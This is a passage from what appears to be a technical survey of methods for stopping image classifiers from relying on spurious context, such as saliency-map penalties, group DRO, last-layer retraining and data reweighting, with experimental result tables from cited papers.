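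Accuracy and reliance describe the network's behaviour, while plausibility and fidelity describe its maps. To measure fidelity, the researchers replace the pixels in $n$ steps and check after each step whether the network still gives its original answer. Let $M_i$ be 1 if it does after $i$ steps that start with the highest-scoring pixels, and 0 otherwise. Let $L_i$ be the same for steps that start with the lowest-scoring pixels. The score is

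$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(L_i-M_i),\qquad w_i=\Big(1-\frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^3$$

so early steps count most.

Suppose a picture has four equal parts, with the garment in one and a coloured square in another, and the network uses only the square. A map that ranks the square first gets the highest possible fidelity, 1 + 0.42 + 0.125 = 1.55, although its plausibility can be zero. A map that puts all its attribution on the garment and ranks the square last has a plausibility of 100% and a fidelity of −1.55. High fidelity therefore means only that the map correctly describes the network's rule, which may be a shortcut.

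### Random masks that worked as well as human ones

An early warning came from visual question answering, in which a network answers a written question about a picture. The network can often guess the answer from the question alone. If "tennis" is the usual answer to "What sport is this?" in training, the network can answer "tennis" without using the picture. A common test, VQA-CPv2, changes how often each answer occurs for each type of question between training and test.

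Two methods, HINT and self-critical reasoning (SCR), had raised accuracy on this test by 8 to 10 points using human markings of the relevant regions. HINT, in its original form, trains the network to rank regions by importance as people do. SCR penalises the network when an irrelevant region influences the correct answer more than a relevant one. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with deliberately wrong markings.

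| Markings | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Human, but reversed | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, and new on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between the kinds of marking were not statistically significant. Human markings improved the maps somewhat but added nothing to accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra loss made the networks rely less on which answers were common in training, which helps on a test where other answers are common. With HINT, accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9%. On a standard test without this shift in common answers, both methods lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

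To check this explanation, the researchers replaced the markings with a loss that pushed the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. The model scored 48.9% on the shifted test when they applied this loss to a fixed 1% of the training examples. Friedrich and colleagues later found a similar effect in pictures of clothing, where CDEP kept most of its benefit with an arbitrary mask.

### The four objectives of VisFIS

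*VisFIS* combines four objectives and passes the random-mask test that HINT and SCR failed. Its networks receive a picture as a set of boxes around detected objects, and the human markings $e$ give the relevance of each box. Let $x_e$ be the picture with the irrelevant boxes blanked out, $x_u$ the picture with the relevant boxes blanked out, and $\tilde e$ the network's attribution. Besides the usual loss on the labels, training minimises a weighted sum of these terms:

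| Objective | Loss | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | $\ell(f(x_e),y)$ | The right answer from the relevant boxes alone |
| Uncertainty | $\mathrm{KL}(\text{uniform}\,\Vert\,f(x_u))$ | Equal probabilities for all answers when only irrelevant boxes remain |
| Invariance | $\lVert\tilde e_u\rVert_1$ | No attribution on irrelevant boxes |
| Alignment | $1-\cos(\tilde e,e)$ | Attribution in the same proportions as the human markings |

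KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\tilde e_u$ is the attribution on the irrelevant boxes. Sufficiency and uncertainty change the input, while invariance and alignment constrain the explanation.

The table gives accuracy on shifted tests for three sets of questions. The scenes in CLEVR-XAI are computer-generated, while GQA and VQA-HAT use photographs.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
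|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| VisFIS, human markings | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS, random markings | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

Networks trained with random markings did worse than those trained ordinarily, so the improvement depended on human knowledge. Training with human markings also raised accuracy on ordinary tests by 1 to 3 points.

But more plausible maps can't explain the whole gain. On CLEVR-XAI, the correlation between the maps and the human markings was 0.29 after ordinary training and only 0.23 with all four objectives. Alignment alone raised the correlation to 0.37 and sufficiency alone lowered it to 0.16, yet their shifted accuracies were almost the same, at 41.6% and 40.9%. Part of the benefit of sufficiency didn't depend on the markings, since blanking out random boxes gave 39.1%.

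### Chest X-rays with planted correlations

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, began with the assumption that a network which generalises well will have maps that highlight the right anatomy. They compared ordinary training with five methods that use masks:

- The original gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues.
- GradMask, which penalises the gradient of the difference between the two categories' scores. In the earlier two-category example, this is simply the size of the ground weight $w$, so the penalty doesn't vanish when the classifier is unsure.
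- Plain masking, which trains only on pictures whose pixels outside the mask are in random order. The network still has to classify whole pictures in the test.
- ActDiff, which gives the network the whole picture $x$ and its masked copy $x_{\text{masked}}$ and penalises the difference between the activations $o$ at a late layer:

$$\lambda\,\lVert o(x_{\text{masked}})-o(x)\rVert_2$$

- Adversarial invariance, which has the same aim as ActDiff. A second network tries to tell from the activations whether the picture was masked, and the classifier learns to make this impossible.

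In the first task, the network had to tell whether a picture contained one cross or two. It trained on 500 artificial pictures with the crosses in random positions. A small box was always at the bottom left when there was one cross and at the bottom right when there were two. The test pictures reversed this rule, and ordinary training got an AUC of 0, the score of a network that relies entirely on the box. Networks trained with ActDiff, adversarial invariance or plain masking all learned to count the crosses. The two gradient penalties stopped the network from relying fully on the box, but training with them was unstable and never reached the best scores. On this task, networks with better maps also generalised better, although plain masking worked while its maps still highlighted the box.

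The researchers then planted correlations in real X-rays. In the first task, the network had to recognise an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and 10% from the NIH, and the test reversed these shares. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the picture, where the two collections differed visibly. In the second task, the network had to recognise pneumonia, and the planted context was the direction of the X-ray beam through the patient, either front to back or back to front. The masks were boxes that experts had drawn around the signs of disease.

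Viviano and colleagues measured plausibility by selecting each map's highest-scoring pixels, as many as the mask contained, and comparing them with the mask. They divided the area the two shared by the total area they covered, so a perfect map scores 1. The table gives averages over ten networks for maps based on input gradients.

| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, map overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, map overlap |
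|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Original penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial invariance | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Plain masking | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

Training with masks often improved generalisation, particularly on the pneumonia task, where ordinary training did far worse than guessing. But better maps did not reliably accompany better generalisation. On the heart task, plain masking had the highest AUC without improving the maps. On pneumonia, GradMask had the best maps but did no better than guessing, while ActDiff had the highest AUC and slightly worse maps than ordinary training. Across all the individual networks, the positive relationship between map quality and generalisation found with the crosses was absent from both X-ray tasks.

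The same methods could reduce performance when there was no planted correlation to correct. On pneumonia, plain masking lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.50, and ActDiff lowered it to 0.60. On the heart task, ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.93 to 0.63, although a search that included much weaker penalties restored the original score.

The results for the original penalty are weak evidence against it. Viviano and colleagues chose its strength by an automatic search, which selected 0.0001, the lowest value allowed, for both tasks with a planted correlation. At that strength, the penalty probably had almost no effect. In a separate experiment they set the strength to 1, and the penalty still didn't help.

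When the validation data in that experiment contained the same correlation as the training data, no method reached an AUC of 0.5 on the shifted pneumonia test, although ordinary training scored 0.92 on the validation data. The better results in the table therefore depended on using shifted data to choose the settings.

The masks may also have left much of the context in place. Zech and colleagues had found that most regions of an X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital, so a network could use only the pixels inside the circle and still identify the collection. A map could then agree perfectly with the mask while the network relied on context. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't remove context inside the mask, and suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a specific location in the image.

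### Clothing on photographic backgrounds

Dembinsky and colleagues removed this uncertainty by building pictures in which they knew exactly where the signal and the context were. The cue matched the garment, one of ten types, in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training pictures, and in 10% of the shifted test pictures, as expected by chance. They trained a ResNet18 from scratch and adapted a vision transformer pretrained on a large image collection. They tested each of the four VisFIS objectives separately, at five strengths, and then all four together.

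Sufficiency, extra training on the garment against a plain background, improved shifted accuracy most, with an average gain that reached 4.8 percentage points. The largest gains came with the coloured square and with backgrounds that matched the garment in 95% of pictures, because masking removes these cues completely. Invariance and alignment, the two objectives that constrain the map, improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average. The uncertainty objective rarely helped, and combining all four objectives did not reliably add up their benefits.

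The methods ranked differently on plausibility. Invariance and alignment raised the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 points on average, while sufficiency raised it only modestly. Training penalised input gradients, and the gains carried over well to other gradient-based attribution maps but much less to maps that measure the effect of hiding parts of the picture.

The tint was hard to correct with any objective. It covers the garment as well as the background, so a picture of the garment alone still contains it. Sufficiency lost much of its advantage here, and the two map objectives came closer to it, but their gains were also small and inconsistent. The transformer started with higher accuracy and had less room to improve, but its results led to the same conclusions.

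The gains in accuracy on the shifted test are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the strength of each objective using scores on that same test. This makes the 1.6-point gain from the map objectives look even weaker.

The measure of reliance also favours sufficiency, because it tests the network on garments against a plain background of average colour, the same kind of picture that sufficiency adds to training. Higher accuracy on these pictures may partly reflect training on similar ones. The shifted test uses complete pictures, so it is better evidence that the network's behaviour changed.

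### When the map becomes the target

Dembinsky and colleagues explain their results with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise it. A map that agrees with the mask may be a useful sign if the network wasn't trained to produce it. Once training rewards agreement, the network can improve its score in ways that have little to do with the evidence it uses to answer.

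A small change to the toy model from the first section illustrates this. That model computes its cow score as 0.2 times shape plus 3 times greenness, so only 6% of its total input gradient is on the cow. Now add the term

$$30\,(a-b)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the brightness of two neighbouring pixels on the cow that are nearly always equal. The new term is close to zero for real pictures, so the answers stay the same. But it adds gradients of 30 and −30 on the cow, which raises the cow's share of the total to 95%. The model still relies on the grass.

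A penalty on the absolute size of the background gradient would not reward this trick, but a network can satisfy it by keeping its output flat around each training picture and changing it between those pictures. Sufficiency is harder to satisfy this way, because the pictures it uses contain no background from which the network could get the answer.

*VisFIS* argues that an explanation's plausibility matters only if the explanation is also faithful. In 4 million test predictions on CLEVR-XAI, when the explanation was highly faithful, about 90% of the predictions with the most plausible explanations were correct, compared with about 12.5% of those with the least plausible. When the explanation was low in faithfulness, plausibility had almost no relationship with accuracy.

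These figures show where correct answers occur, but not what causes them. If a faithful map shows that a network used the wrong object, a wrong answer is likely. Training the network to produce a different map doesn't necessarily change the object it uses, and may only make the map less faithful.

In the clothing experiments, ResNet18 seems to fit this description. When it was trained with all four objectives and the square matched the garment in 95% of training pictures, it became more accurate on the shifted test, relied more on the garment and produced more plausible maps. But fidelity fell for all six types of map that the researchers tried. They think the maps shifted towards the garment more than the network's behaviour did, so the maps no longer showed how much the network still depended on the square.

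Direct tests of reliance did not help predict accuracy on shifted data either. *VisFIS* measured how well networks answered from the relevant boxes alone, how stable their answers were when irrelevant boxes changed, and how unsure they were without the relevant boxes. Across many networks, ordinary test accuracy correlated with shifted accuracy at 0.86. When the three measures were added to the prediction, the correlation was 0.85.

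### Settings in which map penalties work

Some penalties on maps do change the model's behaviour substantially. In *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024) penalised background scores in maps, much as Elisha and colleagues did. They made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score backwards through the layers.

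In one experiment, they added a circle, triangle or square to the background of dog photographs, with a different shape for each of three breeds. They then tested the networks on photographs with the same shapes, without shapes, and with the shapes assigned to the wrong breeds. The table gives the F1 score, averaged over the breeds.

| Training | Same shapes | No shapes | Wrong shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
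| Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Original gradient penalty | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Relevance penalty | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

With the relevance penalty, the shapes had no measurable effect on performance. The gradient penalty reduced their effect but left much of it. The relevance penalty also performed best on real X-rays from hospitals outside the training data. For COVID-19, the F1 score was 0.55 with both ordinary training and the gradient penalty, and 0.77 with the relevance penalty. For tuberculosis, the AUC was 0.58 with ordinary training, 0.73 with the gradient penalty and 0.81 with the relevance penalty.

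Dembinsky and colleagues penalised only input gradients, so their weak results may not apply to penalties on other maps. But the dog test was favourable to the relevance penalty because the shapes lay entirely outside the masks.

Bassi and colleagues also found a limit to training on the signal alone. They trained a network on X-rays in which another network had erased everything but the lungs. On external X-rays, its F1 score was 0.65 when the background was erased in the same way, but 0.22 when the X-rays were left whole. Sufficiency avoids this problem by also training on whole pictures.

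*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared several corrections under harder conditions, with little data and very strong spurious correlations. Methods based on explanations, including the concept-direction penalty of Dreyer and colleagues, generally did better than the others. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which uses an explanation method to generate altered training pictures. Changing the training pictures also worked best in the clothing experiments.

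### Poor masks and undemanding tests

Weak results can also come from the masks. In most experiments on visual question answering, the network receives a list of objects from a separate detector, which may miss an object or misidentify it. The mask marks any detected object that overlaps the relevant location. Reich and Schultz (2024) found in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* that only 30% of the training questions from GQA had all the relevant information in the input. The masks marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, but only 2.6 of them had the right content. If the correct answer is "cow" but the detector has identified the cow as a horse, the mask trains the network to base its answer on an object identified as a horse.

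The researchers corrected the objects in the training inputs and marked only those with the right content. The table shows accuracy on shifted questions for which the detector had found everything relevant.

| Training | Usual inputs and masks | Corrected inputs and masks |
|---|---|---|
| No masks | 55.9% | 62.5% |
| HINT | 54.8% | 64.2% |
| VisFIS | 57.6% | 68.8% |

The benefit of VisFIS over training without masks rose from 1.7 to 6.3 points, and HINT went from slightly harmful to slightly helpful. Much of the improvement came from the corrected inputs, which helped even without masks. The same corrections had no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT. Its questions often depend on common sense, which makes the relevant objects harder to define.

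Another possibility is that the shifted tests don't require the signal. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) reports that a standard network answered 44.6% of the questions in one shifted test correctly. But only 14.9% of all its answers were both correct and based on the relevant objects, so about two-thirds of its correct answers did not properly depend on those objects. On such a test, a network's accuracy and its use of the picture can each improve without the other.

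Reich and Schultz therefore built a stricter test. They kept each question but changed the relevant object in the input, for example from a cat to a dog, so that the correct answer changed too and the network had to use the picture correctly. On this test, training the same kind of network on corrected inputs raised its accuracy from 16.3% to 64.4% and the share of its answers based on the relevant objects from 27.3% to 66.3%.

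This objection applies less to the clothing experiments. When the cue is random, a network that uses only the cue gets about 10% of the answers right, so it can't score well without recognising the garment.

### What a fidelity score assumes

Fidelity scores depend on how the tester removes a feature. *VisFIS* replaces the numbers that describe an object with −1s and measures the change in the network's confidence. Dembinsky and colleagues replace pixels with an average colour and check only whether the answer changes. A map could score well on one measure and badly on the other. Both also test the network on inputs unlike anything in ordinary photographs.

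The training method can also affect the score directly. Where the background matched the garment in 95% of pictures, sufficiency made ResNet18 more accurate on the shifted test and more reliant on the garment, but lowered the fidelity of all six types of map. Sufficiency trains a network to keep its answer when the background is replaced with an average colour. The network may therefore also keep its answer longer when the tester replaces pixels with that colour, in either order, which brings $L_i$ and $M_i$ closer together and lowers the score. This can't be the whole explanation, because tests that added random noise to the pixels instead of replacing them with the average colour led to similar conclusions.

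## What can be done when nobody has marked the context?

Right-reasons training needs masks, which most datasets don't have. Many other methods leave the pixels unmarked and work with whole examples instead. Most of them give more weight to minority examples such as cows on sand, where the context points to the wrong label, and they differ mainly in how they find those examples. (The find-another-explanation procedure needs no human mask either, but somebody still has to choose among the networks it produces.)

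### Minimising the worst group's loss

Finding the minority is easy if the developer has recorded the context of every training example, because context and label together determine its group. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, then minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

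Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. The network never receives the group labels as input, so they are unnecessary after training.

Suppose one classifier uses only the ground and assigns 95% probability to the label that usually goes with it. Its loss is 0.05 on cows on grass and 3.00 on cows on sand, so its average loss is 0.20 when 5% of the examples are minority examples. Another classifier uses only the shape and assigns 80% probability to the right label in every picture, for a loss of 0.22 in every group. Ordinary training selects the ground classifier because its average loss is lower, while group DRO selects the shape classifier because its worst-group loss is 0.22 rather than 3.00.

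A large network can get around the new objective by memorising the training pictures. Once it fits them all, the loss is close to zero in every group, which leaves almost nothing to correct. With standard settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%, but on the hair-colour task it scored 41.1%, the same as ordinary training.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore made weight decay 10,000 times stronger on Waterbirds, so that the networks could no longer fit all the training data. Group DRO then reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst group, while ordinary training fell to 21.3%. When a network can't fit everything, fitting the large groups lowers its average loss most, so ordinary training fits the small ones poorly. Stopping training early had a similar effect, with 86.0% for group DRO and 6.7% for ordinary training.

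Even then, accuracy dropped by 15.4 points between training and test in the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. The researchers proposed adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, with $C$ chosen by the developer, so that training gives more weight to small groups.

### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) starts from the idea that a network may have learned the signal even when it answers by the context. The researchers trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, and its worst-group accuracy was 73.8%. When they tested the same network on birds against plain grey, it scored 93.7%, nearly as high as the 95.5% of a network trained on such pictures. The first network could recognise the birds, but the scenery had more influence on its answers.

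The last layer of a classifier is usually linear: it takes the features that the earlier layers have computed and adds them up with weights. Kirichenko and colleagues change only those weights:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer and keep everything before it fixed.
3. Train a new last layer on a small held-out set in which every group has the same number of examples.

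They repeat step 3 ten times with different balanced subsets and average the weights. Because the balanced set is small compared with the number of features, they also add a penalty that pushes many of the weights to zero. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on hair colour.

The network had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, so some of its knowledge of birds may have come from there. But the method also worked on networks without this earlier training, in experiments with pictures that joined an easy pair of handwritten digits to a harder image. When the easy half matched the label in 95% or 99% of training pictures, a new last layer recovered nearly all the accuracy achievable from the harder half.

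Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), however, applied last-layer retraining to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can help the groups on which the classifier performs worst but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations. A new last layer also can't use a feature that the earlier layers never computed, which becomes a serious limit when context and label always agree.

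### Finding the minority from a network's mistakes

If nobody has recorded the context, the developer can try to infer it. Networks tend to learn an easy context early, so a partly trained network should misclassify many of the minority examples. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains a network briefly, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and then trains a new network on the full dataset with those examples repeated many times.

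On Waterbirds, the collected errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but more than half of the errors were waterbirds on water, which are majority examples. Liu and colleagues suspect that the brief training missed these because all waterbirds are scarce, at 23% of the data. Leaving them out lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every error with a random picture from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%, so the method seems to work by changing the proportions of the groups rather than by finding especially instructive pictures.

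*Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) uses the first network's answers differently, as rough labels for the context. If that network has learned the background rule, it classifies everything on grass as a cow, so its answers indicate the background. On Waterbirds, they matched the true background 94.7% of the time. A second network then learns from comparisons. Training moves its internal representation of a cow on grass closer to that of a cow the first network classified as a camel, probably one on sand, and further from that of a camel the first network classified as a cow, probably one on grass.

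They also prove why this should help. Within a class, let $d$ be the largest average distance between the representations of two groups. With high probability,

$$L_{\text{worst}}-L_{\text{average}}\;\le\;B\,C_1\,d\;+\;\max_g\,C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(k/\delta)}{n_g}}$$

where $B$ limits the size of the last layer's weights, $C_1$ how fast the loss can change and $C_2$ the loss itself, $k$ is the number of groups in the class, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. With two groups, 56 examples in the smaller one and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term alone is 0.73 times the largest possible loss. The theorem therefore explains why bringing the groups together is a sensible aim, but guarantees very little on a dataset like Waterbirds.

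Both methods depend on the first network making mistakes where the context is misleading. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, training that network for 40 to 60 passes through the data worked well, while much shorter or longer training gave less informative errors. When Zhang and colleagues replaced a quarter of the context labels in a coloured-digit task with random ones, worst-group accuracy fell from 80.6% to 53.2% with their method and from 78.4% to 43.6% with Just Train Twice.

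### Choosing a tenth of the data

A recent alternative keeps ordinary training and changes what goes into it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* scores every training example for two kinds of difficulty, using two networks:

1. Train a network that, after each pass, gives more weight to examples it already finds easy. This exaggerates its reliance on the context.
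2. Freeze that network and train another, adding the logarithms of the frozen network's probabilities to the new network's scores.
3. Average each example's loss over the whole of training, separately for the two networks.
4. Select the examples with high losses in the context network, then fill the remaining places from the rest according to the other network's losses.

Step 2 makes the context less useful to learn again. If the frozen network assigns a 95% probability to "cow" for a picture of a cow on grass, the added logarithms already favour the right answer by 2.9, so the picture has little effect on the new network. For a cow on sand, they favour "camel" by the same amount, and the new network has to find enough evidence in the animal to outweigh them.

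Ordinary training on the selected 10% of Waterbirds, about 480 pictures, reached 91.9% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 81.2% for training on the full dataset with the two classes weighted equally. The training set contains 240 minority pictures, so a selection of this size that included all of them would be half minority. Randomly selecting equal numbers from each group did slightly better, at 92.7%, but required the group labels that the scores replace.

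The table sets the methods side by side. All the figures come from Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison except those for data selection.

| Training | Context labels needed | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set, for tuning | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Correct-N-Contrast | Validation set, for tuning | 88.5% | 90.9% |
| Ordinary, on equal groups | Training and validation sets | 89.1% | – |
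| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Data selection | None | 91.9% | 92.8% |
| Last layer retrained | Validation set, for tuning and training | 92.9% | 94.2% |

Differences of a point or two between methods mean little, since ordinary training scores from 60.0% to 81.2% in these papers, depending on how the researchers tuned it. The fourth row shows ordinary training on four groups of equal size. Only 56 pictures show waterbirds on land, so the four groups total at most 224 pictures, yet training on them beats two more elaborate methods that use the full dataset. Much of the problem on Waterbirds therefore comes from the unequal sizes of the groups.

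### Separating context from signal inside the network

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared rebalancing with methods that act on the network's internal representation. Most of these methods split the representation into a part $z_1$ that predicts the label and a part $z_2$ that predicts the context. Training then adds a penalty on any statistical dependence between the two:

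$$L_{\text{prediction}}+\lambda\,D(z_1,z_2)$$

One version of $D$ is distance correlation, which is zero only when the parts are independent. Another estimates their mutual information with an additional network. An adversarial method instead keeps a single representation and trains it so that another classifier can't recover the context from it.

The researchers made the context match the label in 95% of training pictures, then reversed the correlation in the test. The contexts were stroke thickness in handwritten digits, the patient's sex in chest X-rays that may show fluid around the lungs, and an artificial filter over retinal scans. Rebalancing means repeating pictures with rare combinations of context and label. The table gives AUCs on the reversed tests. The last column shows how accurately a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the part of the representation meant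 for the disease, where 50% is ideal.

| Training | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retina | Sex readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% |

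On the X-rays, rebalancing alone did nearly as well as any other method, though it left more information about sex in the representation. On the retina scans, adding distance correlation clearly helped. Mutual information matched the combination of rebalancing and distance correlation, but took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays instead of 3.

The benchmark doesn't include right-reasons training, so it doesn't show which of the two approaches works better. But it does cover contexts that nobody can outline with a mask, such as a patient's sex on an X-ray or a filter that affects the whole scan. Either can be labeled with one word. Müller and Berens also caution that a network may learn another shortcut once training has suppressed the known one.

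### When context and label always agree

Every method that reweights examples needs some minority examples. So far, 950 of the 1,000 training pictures have shown a cow or camel on its usual ground, and 50 have shown one on the other animal's. Suppose instead that all 500 cows are on grass and all 500 camels are on sand. The shape rule still misclassifies one animal in twenty.

| | Background rule, 950/50 | Shape rule, 950/50 | Background rule, 1,000/0 | Shape rule, 1,000/0 |
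|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 95% | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| Accuracy with groups weighted equally | 50% | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| Depends on pixels marked as ground | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Weighting the groups equally exposes the background rule's errors when the training set has 50 minority pictures. If it has none, the background rule is right on every training picture, so no weighting can make it score worse than the shape rule. Group DRO then favours the background rule too, because it optimises for the worst group among those present in the data.

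The methods that infer the groups fail for the same reason. A network that has learned the background rule makes no errors on the training data, so Just Train Twice has no misclassified examples to repeat. Correct-N-Contrast needs cows that the first network called camels, and there are none; Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that every group appears at least once in training. Selecting a tenth of the data doesn't help, because the correlation is as perfect there as in the whole. Separating the representation into two independent parts also fails, because if context and label always match, two parts that predict them correctly can't be independent.

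If someone marks the ground in each picture, the last row of the table is the same in both halves, because a mask describes pixels and doesn't depend on how often cows stand on sand. A strong enough penalty therefore favours the shape rule even though the background rule fits the labels better.

The experiments with masks support this, though unevenly. The gradient penalty worked on the original Decoy MNIST, where the grey square matched the digit in every training picture, but Rao and colleagues' rectangles helped much less on Waterbirds without minority examples. The mask still contains the information, but a given method may extract little of it.

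Last-layer retraining falls in between. The training set can't provide balanced examples, but a small new set might. When Kirichenko and colleagues removed all minority examples from Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on whole pictures but 94% on birds shown against a grey background. The earlier layers therefore still contained the information needed to train a new last layer.

That doesn't always hold. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, joined handwritten digits to photographs of cars, trucks, cats and dogs. The label depended only on the photograph, but in training one digit appeared only with cars and cats, and the other only with trucks and dogs. The network learned to use the digit to narrow the answer to two categories, then the photograph to choose between them. When shown a dog with the digit that had appeared with cars and cats, it answered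 "cat" 99% of the time.

Retraining the last layer on all the combinations raised accuracy from 49.2% to 68.1%, but a network trained on the photographs alone reached 87.8%. The original network could tell vehicles from animals 96.8% of the time, but during training the digit had always shown whether an animal was a cat or a dog, so training did little to make the earlier layers distinguish the two.

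Perfect correlations occur in real datasets. Some of the COVID-19 datasets had one, and in the skin collection the most dangerous group, malignant lesions with a coloured patch, is empty. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* argues that a correlation's strength shouldn't decide whether it counts as spurious, and notes that many detection methods assume that some examples lack the shortcut. A mask can mark the coloured patch, but it is much less useful against the source of an X-ray, which has no single location.

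### What each kind of information costs

Choosing a context label for each example is usually quicker than drawing a rectangle, but it becomes a lot of work when the dataset is large or the context complicated. Liu and colleagues give the example of detecting toxic online comments, where annotators would have to record every demographic identity each comment mentions. Their method needs context labels only for tuning. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled validation pictures were enough to keep worst-group accuracy at 86.9%, but with about half as many it fell to 76.0%.

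Each mask takes longer to make than a context label, but a few dozen may be enough, as Rao and colleagues found with rectangles. An annotator can also outline the object without knowing that the grass is the problem, but would need to know that to record context labels.

Collecting new data is sometimes the easiest option and sometimes impossible. Somebody can photograph a few dozen cows on beaches, but doctors can't withhold intensive care from people with asthma to balance a dataset.

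Comparisons often leave out the data needed for tuning. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings for Just Train Twice by average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, below the 72.6% that ordinary training reached when tuned on the worst group. Viviano and colleagues' pneumonia experiments showed the same weakness in right-reasons training. Both approaches therefore usually need some tuning data in which the link is broken.

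Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that anyone who has such data should train on it rather than only use it for tuning. Retraining a last layer takes minutes and has one setting to choose, so it is the obvious method to try first. Masks are worth making mainly when minority examples are unavailable and people can mark where the context is. Kirichenko and colleagues also suggest combining the two methods by using masks to choose which features the last layer uses.

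### When the context should stay

All these methods assume that the classifier is better off without the context. In the earlier example with a noisy signal, ignoring the ground lowers accuracy by five points as long as the ground stays as reliable as it was in training. The shape rule is better only if fewer than 90% of the animals the classifier sees in use stand on their usual ground. Whether to suppress a context therefore depends on how much its link to the label is likely to weaken, which can't be learned from the training data.

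Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, argue against treating every link between an object and its background as harmful. For example, a partly hidden bear is easier to identify in its habitat. They cite an experiment on ImageNet in which a classifier trained only on backgrounds recognised nearly 75% of the pictures that a classifier trained only on objects got wrong.

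Their own method keeps the two sources apart until the end. A general detector proposes boxes around possible objects, each with a score $w$ for how much it looks like a complete object. A classifier then gives an answer with confidence $p$ for each cropped box, and another, with confidence $p_{\text{full}}$, for the whole picture. The method picks the box with the highest $w\,p$ and uses its answer if

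$$w\,p \;>\; w_{\max}\,p_{\text{full}}$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the highest object score in the picture. Otherwise, it uses the answer for the whole picture. When the picked box also has the highest object score, the rule simply takes the more confident of the two answers. Nobody has to supply masks or context labels, and an existing classifier can work without retraining.

The table compares the three options. ConvNeXt is an image classifier, and SigLIP2 is a model that matches pictures with text. ImageNet-A contains difficult photographs, and Spawrious contains generated pictures of dog breeds, with backgrounds that change between training and test. For the mushrooms and Spawrious, the researchers also trained the classifier on cropped objects.

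| Model and test | Whole picture | Object only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2, ImageNet | 82.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| ConvNeXt, mushroom species | 47.6% | 45.0% | 48.2% |
| SigLIP2, ImageNet-A | 60.9% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
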